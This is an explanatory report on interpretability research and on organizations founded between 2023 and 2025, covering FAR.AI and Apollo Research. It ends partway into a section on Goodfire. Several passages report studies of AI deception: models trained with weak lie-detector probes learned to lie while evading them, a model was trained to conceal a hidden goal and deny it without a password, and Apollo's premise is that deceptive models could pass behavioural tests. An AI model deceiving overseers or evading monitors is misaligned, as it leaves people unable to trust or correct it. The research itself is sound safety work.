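# Interpretability organizations and startups founded between 2023 and 2025

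## What interpretability is and where it was done before 2023

Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute and how those computations lead to an output. Engineers train a network by adjusting up to billions of numerical weights to improve its outputs, rather than writing its rules by hand, so they can run it without being able to say why it gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and algorithms a person can understand. Evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually from its outputs alone.

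Until 2022, a few AI companies, some university groups and a couple of small organizations did most interpretability research. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and entrepreneurs founded new organizations to do it, including the evaluation organization Apollo Research, the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Existing groups such as FAR.AI also took it up. Most of these organizations started from the same few ideas.

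### Activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model in which each list has 512 entries.

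Reading such a list one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons rather than the value of one. The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties humans can understand, but that would exclude any property a network discovered before humans did. They tentatively settled on properties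 to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons, where each activation is a point on a plane, might have to represent three features: the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the text is in French, and the text is computer code. Only two directions on a plane can be at right angles to each other, so three have to overlap, and the furthest apart they can all be is 120 degrees. The bridge direction could then be (1, 0), French (−0.5, 0.87) and code (−0.5, −0.87). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement.

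An English text that mentions the bridge with strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives that feature's reading, which is 2 for the bridge and −1 for both French and code. The negative readings are interference from the overlap. A ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them, so all three features are recovered correctly from two numbers.

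The readings become wrong when features occur together. A French text about the bridge, with both features at strength 2, gives (1, 1.73), and each feature reads as 1 instead of 2. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel to (0, 0), the same result as a text with none of them.

Overlapping features interfere little only if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions and varied how often the features appeared. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have much more room, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.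 But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would apply to real networks.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether some property is present. To build one for the bridge, a researcher runs the model on texts that mention it and texts that don't, and records the activations at some layer. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first, which gives a direction. A new text's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. In the two-neuron layer, projecting onto (1, 0) gives 2 for the bridge text and −1 for a French text that doesn't mention the bridge, so any cutoff between −1 and 2 separates them.

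A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read even from randomly initialized networks.

Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction, by changing the activations while the model runs. For example, a French text that has nothing to do with the bridge is at (−1, 1.73). Adding (3, 0) raises the bridge reading to 2, so later layers receive the signal they would get if the text had mentioned the bridge. It also lowers the French reading from 2 to 0.5, because the two directions overlap. Such side effects are a persistent problem with steering.

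In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic turned this feature up and put the modified model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

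The direction that best detects a concept in a language model is not necessarily the one that best changes it, although researchers often reuse a probe for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared the two in three models with two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review is positive. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best probing direction to the difference between the two classes' average activations. The best probe tilts away from that difference to avoid directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which makes it better at classifying texts but worse for steering.

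### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list a layer's features without naming them in advance. It is a small separate network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a list of coefficients *c*, one for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimizes

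‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, which grows when the dictionary leaves information out. The term α‖c‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values times a constant α that the researcher chooses. Every feature used adds to this penalty. A high α gives short descriptions that lose detail, while the descriptions at a low α are accurate but have too many active features to make sense of.

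The bridge example shows why reconstruction alone is not enough. The activation (2, 0) can be written as the bridge direction times 2, or as bridge times 3 plus French times 1 plus code times 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favors the one that uses only the bridge. The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind understate how strongly features are present, because lowering the bridge coefficient slightly below 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Several later designs are meant to correct this.

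People or other models label the features afterwards, based on what activates them. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded to apostrophes. Removing it from the activations lowered the prediction of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to write "let's" and possessives. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens.

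Those results made SAEs the fashionable method of 2023 and 2024, when several of the new organizations were starting. Opinion has since cooled. Neel Nanda, who was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, described SAEs in his summary as the field's biggest bet and one that fell short of initial expectations. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. This result casts doubt on the tests as much as on the SAEs. The debate continues, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering.

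### Who did this work before 2023

University researchers took up interpretability early. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a community of language researchers who were analyzing the insides of neural networks by 2016, held their own workshop from 2018 and had a track at their field's main conference in 2020. Probes were one of their standard tools, but were also often criticized, as some early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

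The mechanistic branch developed separately. Chris Olah coined its name at OpenAI, where he and colleagues published a series of online articles on image-recognition networks between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worked at OpenAI in those years, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand what happens inside neural networks. Members of the group then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 began studying language models, which the university researchers had been studying for years. Several of those researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods without citing them.

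In November 2022, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* listed five organizations working in the field, besides academics and independent researchers. Three were large AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind the following year. The other two were much smaller. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on methods for establishing which parts of a network cause a behavior, and ran a training course called MLAB. Conjecture itself was a young company in London.

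### Why jobs were few and outsiders lacked access

With only five employers, the field offered few jobs. In 2025, when several of the new organizations already existed, Eric Ho guessed in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. This is only a guess, and Ho headed a company that was recruiting, but the number for 2022 was presumably lower.

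Demand for interpretability research came mainly from worry about AI risk. Conjecture wrote that most researchers in the field valued the work for its use in safety, and charities close to the effective altruism movement funded much of it with grants. Its value for safety was unproven, and arguably still is. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor sympathetic to the field, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that the gains so far seemed to come mostly from behavioral tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. Potts would still invest in it for the long term, expecting behavioral tests to fail as the stakes rise.

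The field was also hard to enter. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most mechanistic researchers shared their results on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and some people in AI safety opposed publication because they feared it would speed up AI development. A student whose supervisor was outside these circles might never come across the work. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, Nanda took a degree at Cambridge, did research internships, and then worked at two of the five employers, Anthropic and DeepMind, with a period of independent research in between. Mentorship programs such as MATS, which started in 2021, were only beginning to offer a more regular route.

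Researchers who taught themselves then had trouble getting access to models. Interpretability research requires a model's weights and activations, but a company that sells a model through a website or programming interface normally returns only its text. Developers had commercial and safety reasons to keep the rest private; Anthropic did not disclose even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet when it published the features it had found in the model. Outsiders could download smaller open models, but Conjecture noted that large ones were prohibitively difficult for most researchers to handle, and that standard software was built to run models efficiently, not to expose and edit their internals. Nanda was writing a free library to fill that gap.

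Computing power set a further limit. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their autoencoder on 8 billion activation samples, even though the language model they studied had only one layer. Outsiders could still contribute if they kept to small models. Cunningham and colleagues, who published their SAE paper a few weeks before Anthropic's, were affiliated with EleutherAI (a volunteer-based research group), MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the newly founded Apollo Research.

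*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, as well as Apollo Research, Decode Research, FAR.AI and Leap Laboratories. Conjecture had listed none of the last four in 2022.

### Legal forms and funding rounds

An interpretability organization's legal form largely determines who can fund it. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit, named after a section of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt charity. It has no owners and may not distribute profits, and US donors can generally deduct what they give.

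Getting charitable status takes time and paperwork, so many new projects begin under a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor is an established charity that receives and manages money for a project without that status, usually for a percentage of the donations.

A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, but it can pay dividends and sell shares like any other for-profit company.

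Startups sell those shares to investors in successive rounds, and each round normally leaves earlier owners with a smaller percentage of the company. A seed round pays for a small team to try an idea, often before there is much of a product. A Series A usually follows once the company can show that the idea works or that customers want it. A Series B pays for expansion and typically raises more money at a higher valuation.

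## FAR.AI: interpretability as one program of a larger nonprofit

FAR.AI is an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on interpretability among other subjects. Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded it in July 2022, before the period this report covers. Gleave had worked at Google DeepMind and completed a doctorate at UC Berkeley that year. For most of 2022, the group operated under a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. It incorporated as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that October, according to *We are committed to transparency*, its page on finances and policies.

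FAR.AI deliberately pursued a broad range of research. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organization, which then had 12 full-time staff, contrasted its "diverse portfolio of projects" with the approach of labs that commit to a single research direction. A major subject was robustness, including finding weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human.

### Funding and staff

The first grants for interpretability were small. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave $50,000 for work with Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Stanford. It gave another $100,000 for a project led by Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the network design behind leading language models. It also gave $625,000 in general support.

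Later grants were much larger and mostly had other purposes. In September 2025 the same foundation committed $28,675,000 over three years to expand the technical team, start a fellowship program and set up a governance team, according to the copy of its grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI reported total commitments of over $30 million for 2025 and named four other principal supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the September grant is part of that total, most of the money came from one foundation. FAR.AI could not easily replace that funding with commercial work, because it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total to protect its independence.

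In 2024, FAR.AI had $24.3 million in revenue and $8.6 million in expenses, according to a summary of its tax filing on Longterm Wiki. Charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue when the funder commits it, so expenses better indicate the organization's size. By July 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, 20 of them technical. Most of the others worked on operations, events and communications.

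### Codebook features

The collaboration with Tamkin led to a method that changes a network to make it easier to interpret, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a finished model without changing it. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, into a model's layers. When a layer computes an activation, the codebook finds the *k* codes most similar to it in direction and passes on their sum instead. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model to do its usual task with this bottleneck in place.

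A code is either on or off. In the two-neuron layer from the Golden Gate Bridge example, with the three feature directions as codes and *k* = 1, the activations (2, 0) and (0.5, 0) would both become (1, 0). This makes it easier to tell what a code responds to, but it discards information about how strongly the feature was present.

Tamkin and colleagues first tested a small model trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The layers they examined had only 128 neurons, too few for every state and every combination of a state and a digit to have its own. Some codes still matched single states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Replacing the active codes with those of another state made the model continue the sequence as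 if the machine were in that state.

Adding codebooks reduced performance considerably. The version they analyzed, with one code active at a time, produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, against 97% for the original model. Allowing 128 active codes raised this to 96%, but made each activation a sum of 128 codes, which is harder to interpret. They also put codebooks into a language model with 410 million parameters, and its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 50.5% to 46.7%. That is about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, and few developers would accept such a loss for readability.

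### A network that plans

FAR.AI's most detailed reverse-engineering work is on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Earlier researchers had used probes to show that it stores a plan of its future moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network makes that plan.

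The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and could label 75. They found that 59 hold parts of the plan and called these path channels. If the network is going to push a box two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Anyone who knows the labels can read the plan directly from the channels, which is rarely possible with single neurons in a language model.

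To check the labels, the researchers erased the path channels' stored state from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The researchers also edited channels to make the network take a different move. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probes. Editing the player-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probes. The probes had put some of their weight on channels that only correlated with the plan.

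The network starts a plan by activating path channels next to the boxes and targets. Small groups of weights, the "plan extension kernels" of the title, then extend each path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps so another route can replace it. If two routes from the same square remain, they suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

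Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Safety researchers had worried that such a system's goal might differ from the one it was trained on. This network's goal does differ, though harmlessly. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels do not represent a path's length, and the network usually chooses short paths only because they connect first. It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models, which have no board on which to look for a plan.

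### Training with a lie detector

FAR.AI's 2025 study of lie detectors used a setup closer to how companies train commercial models. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on people's preferences between answers, which can reward a convincing lie over an unwelcome truth. A probe can flag many lies that people miss, but if its output influences training, the model might learn to evade the probe instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when each happens, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

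They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. The probe entered the training signal as follows:

1. Cundy and Gleave took 5% of the examples, with correct labels, and trained a probe on the model's activations at its middle layer, at the last token of each answer. They chose a cutoff above which an answer counted as a lie.
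2. They ran the probe on the remaining examples and gave each answer a reward: 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. This stood in for human raters who like lies unless someone points them out.
3. They turned the rewards into simulated choices. The probability of preferring answer A to answer B was exp(*R*ᴬ) / (exp(*R*ᴬ) + exp(*R*ᴮ)), where *R* is the reward. A missed lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, while the truth beat a caught lie 88% of the time.
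4. They trained the model on these choices with one of two algorithms. DPO learns directly from the existing pairs of answers. GRPO first trains a separate reward model to predict the choices. The language model then writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average.

The probe affected training only through the labels. Another model then judged how often the trained model's answers were deceptive.

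The outcome depended heavily on the share of lies that the probe caught during labeling. When the probe caught 95% of them, the model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers. When the probe caught 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies would have passed the probe. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 80%. DPO was safer. With a probe that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers. FAR.AI's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), puts DPO's lying rate at no more than 65% with weak probes. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Under GRPO, the model tries many answers and gets feedback on each, so it can discover which lies succeed, whereas DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per question.

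The third condition was how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO maximized

*R* − β·*D*ₖₗ

where *D*ₖₗ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference version, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a very low β, every answer followed one evasive template that began with a note of caution and "Initial reports suggest". With a probe that caught about 91%, β mattered much less.

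Successful lies were still rewarded when detectors were strong, but there were so few examples of them that the reward model did not learn to favor them. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model trained on the exact rewards, GRPO generally produced more deception at the same detection rate. This is a bad sign for larger models, which need fewer examples to learn a pattern. But probes also become more accurate as models grow, and the study found no clear trend across models of one, three and eight billion parameters.

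Cundy and Gleave applied the probe to the original model's activations, not to those of the model they had trained. The trained model therefore learned to evade the probe only through the wording of its lies, and the experiment does not show whether it would learn to disguise its own activations. Other language models wrote the dataset's answers, so the probe was trained on lies that Llama had read rather than told.

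Cundy and Gleave recommend training with probes that catch over 90% of lies, an algorithm such as DPO, and a substantial β, while keeping separate detectors out of training to check for evasion. Researchers disagree about whether developers should use model internals in training at all, most prominently over Goodfire's work.

### Lie detection since 2025

FAR.AI's deception team continued in this direction in March 2026 with *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, which argues for detectors that read a model's activations as well as its outputs. A monitor that only questions a model may find no evidence of a hidden goal in its replies. To illustrate this, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless given a password.

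The team believes that in typical reinforcement learning, evading probes will be harder for models than evading monitors of their outputs. A model needs its internal representations to perform tasks, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and ordinary training puts less pressure on them than on outputs. The 2025 results are compatible with this view because the labels in that work directly rewarded lies that the probe missed. But the team concedes that nobody knows how well probes work on kinds of deception they were not trained on.

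In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving showed that many models trained to demonstrate lying did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier successes and failures of lie detection are hard to interpret. They built 13 models with verified hidden beliefs. *Did you lie?* concluded that detectors reliable enough to be a core part of the argument that a model is safe were still "far away". In another 2026 study, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, detectors fine-tuned to spot lies sometimes barely beat models that were only prompted to do so.

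### What FAR.AI offers others

Much of FAR.AI's influence on interpretability may come from supporting researchers it doesn't employ. Its shared office in Berkeley, FAR.Labs, had 40 active members at the end of 2023. Open Philanthropy later granted $1.7 million over three years for the office and $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*, 2024). FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers, funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It considered only people nominated by established experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

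Its workshops bring interpretability researchers together with people who might use their results. In February 2026, about 25 researchers met in San Francisco to discuss deception. The speakers included Micah Carroll of OpenAI and two members of Cadenza Labs, who presented a benchmark for lie detectors, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. A broader meeting in July drew nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, and the limits of probes were one of many subjects discussed, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). That month FAR.AI also opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. The nonprofit tests unreleased models for developers such as OpenAI and runs evaluations for the EU AI Office, according to its job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

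### What breadth gives interpretability, and what it costs

The lie detector study shows the main advantage of a broad organization. It required knowledge of probes, preference training and how systems exploit a flawed measure, the last of which FAR.AI's robustness researchers had studied in other settings. A specialized group could have built the probe but would have needed partners for much of the rest. A broad nonprofit also has less at stake in any one method. Cundy and Gleave found that a detector based on sparse autoencoders was generally worse than a simpler one trained on the raw activations, so they used the simpler one. That result would have been much more awkward for an organization founded to develop sparse autoencoders.

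The disadvantage is that FAR.AI has to justify interpretability work against everything else it could do. An undated donation page, *FAR.AI*, lists interpretability as one of three research areas, alongside robustness and preference learning. By 2026 the organization called itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit" and emphasized "real-world manifestations of large-scale AI risks". Its overview did not mention interpretability. The work on deception fits that description well, because a developer could use a lie detector. Reverse-engineering a Sokoban-playing network is harder to defend on those terms, even though that work explained its network far more completely than the lie detector study explained Llama.

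The two grants that named interpretability or a more interpretable architecture as their purpose totaled $150,000, about half a percent of the September 2025 grant. General funds presumably paid for much of the later interpretability research, so that figure understates what FAR.AI spent on it. However, FAR.AI's leadership can move general funds to another program whenever it judges that program more useful.

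## Apollo Research: an interpretability team inside an evaluation organization

Apollo Research is an organization in London that tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. Until 2025 it also had an interpretability team, which invented parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into simpler components. Interpretability was half of Apollo's original research plan, whereas at FAR.AI it was one subject among several.

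### Two ways to look for deception

Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and several colleagues launched Apollo in May 2023, with Hobbhahn as chief executive and Sharkey as chief strategy officer. Sharkey had previously worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, according to his MATS profile.

The founders used "deception" to mean that a model appears to have the aims its developers intended while concealing that it does not. In its launch announcement, Apollo Research (2023) called deception a crucial part of many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. Reliable detection would give developers evidence about whether a model is deceptive before they release it, and let researchers quickly check whether an attempted remedy works.

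Apollo divided its research between behavioral evaluations and interpretability. The evaluations team would break deception down into the abilities it requires and test models for each. The interpretability team would work on reading a model's internal state, starting with the problem of superposition.

Apollo Research's funding appeal from that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, makes the clearest case for doing both, arguing that a sufficiently advanced deceptive model could pass every behavioral test. If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, but its activations might still reveal its deception. But the founders did not think interpretability was ready for the most capable models, so the two teams worked separately at first and planned to combine their methods later.

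### Early funding

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $1,535,480 for startup costs. The grant page, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, describes the organization's focus as interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive. Open Philanthropy later gave it $2,178,700 for general support and, in describing that grant, listed capability evaluations before interpretability.

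In its 2023 appeal on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public, Apollo asked for about $600,000 to hire three people, one for each team and a third for either. Each hire would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing. Apollo said it had received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others, enough to pay the existing team for about a year.

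Two donors, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, agreed to give $300,000 between them. Hubinger, who had mentored Hobbhahn at MATS, was especially enthusiastic about combining deception evaluations with interpretability, but worried that a small organization would struggle to get access to the best models. Hume thought that outsiders could do useful work in both areas without much computing power. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, wanted Apollo to stay a nonprofit rather than sell audits. Apollo was already planning to become a public benefit corporation within a year, so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding.

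### From activations to weights

The interpretability team started with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sharkey supervised the MATS participants behind the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and in 2024 the team published a version of SAEs designed to find the features that matter to a model's output, according to Apollo Research's review of its first year. By the end of that year the team had become critical of existing methods. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) refers to "many issues with current interpretability methods (some of which we helped develop)".

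The main complaint was that a list of features does not explain how the network computes them. Sharkey gave an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Activations may differ between pictures of cats in two positions, so a large enough dictionary can list two cat features, which researchers call feature splitting. But the network may process all cats the same way, and then the distinction exists only in the data. Sharkey argued that finding out which distinctions a network uses requires looking at its computations, which depend on its weights.

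A network's weights store whatever it learns in training, so the team looked for separate mechanisms in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers. Changing them should change the output when the input is about the sky, but removing them should make no difference on most other inputs.

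### The first version of parameter decomposition

A network's weights can be written as one long list of numbers. Braun and colleagues split this list, θ, into components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A network's weights can be split into components in endless ways, so the researchers set three conditions. The components must be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights; minimal, meaning the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input; and simple, meaning each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

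The Golden Gate Bridge example shows what a good decomposition looks like. Suppose a tiny network receives the strengths of three features (the bridge, French and code), compresses them into two neurons, and must recover all three. Its weight matrix W has one column per feature: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network multiplies its input by W, multiplies the result by W with rows and columns swapped, and applies a ReLU. If the input contains only the bridge, at strength 2, the output is (2, 0, 0).

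The natural components are three matrices, each with one of W's columns and zeros everywhere else. They add up to W, so they are faithful. Only the first matters for the bridge input, because the output is still (2, 0, 0) without the other two. Each is also as simple as a matrix can be, because it has rank one, meaning it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not find these components, since they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

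In a real network nobody knows the components in advance, so the method learns them by reducing three penalties. The faithfulness penalty is the squared difference between the components' sum and the network's weights. The minimality penalty is based on estimates of how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. The method runs the network with only the *k* highest contributors and penalizes any change in the output. The simplicity penalty grows with the rank of the components in use. The estimates of contribution are called attributions, which is why the method is named attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component changed slightly.

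Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models where they had a good idea of the right answer:

- **Superposition.** In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, APD recovered the columns of W for five features in two dimensions and for 40 features in ten. The learned columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. But they were too short, at 89% and 94% of the correct length.
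- **More functions than neurons.** A network with 50 neurons learned to compute 100 functions, each of which doubles its input if the input is positive and leaves it unchanged otherwise. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers deleted half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. Deleting the relevant ones made it much worse. Some components had also taken on part of a second function.
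- **Functions spread over two layers.** APD again found components for individual functions, even though each function used neurons in both layers. More of the components mixed two functions than in the one-layer model.

The third result is probably the most distinctive, since a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's activations cannot recover a mechanism that spans two layers. But all these networks were tiny, and even on them APD worked only within a narrow range of settings.

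### The stochastic version

The team addressed these problems a few months later in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which identifies three main obstacles to using APD on larger models. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose *k*, the number of active components, without knowing the right value. And gradients are often a poor guide to which components matter. On The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz described a case where a crucial component looks unimportant because it is already at its best value, so small changes to it have almost no effect.

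Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a full component stores a million numbers, while a rank-one piece stores only 2,000. Researchers can later group pieces that work together.

SPD also replaces gradients and *k* with a direct test of whether the network can do without a piece. For each input, a small trained function assigns every piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

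*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)·*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 can shrink by any amount. The method penalizes changes in the network's output, and also penalizes high values of *g*, so that only pieces the network needs keep a high importance.

In the bridge example, the French and code pieces should have *g* = 0. Multiplying them by, say, 0.3 and 0.8 leaves the output at (2, 0, 0). If the function wrongly gave the bridge piece *g* = 0 as well, a multiplier of 0.5 would reduce the output to (0.5, 0, 0), because the network uses that piece twice. Training would then raise the bridge piece's importance.

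SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy models from the first paper, with less tuning. In the superposition models, the learned columns were now 99% and 101% of the correct length. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested SPD for feature splitting by adding a second, rank-two matrix to the five-feature model. SPD had 20 pieces for each matrix but used five for the original and two for the new one, leaving the rest close to zero. APD failed on this model.

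APD and SPD disagreed about the earlier network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. APD had split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD treated them as a single mechanism that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's answer was wrong, probably because of a badly chosen *k*. They had designed the network themselves but had still been unsure of the right answer beforehand. This is worrying for language models, where nobody has an answer to check against.

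### A language model, at Goodfire

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq had by then moved to Goodfire, where they continued the work. Other researchers extended SPD to small transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed an entire language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

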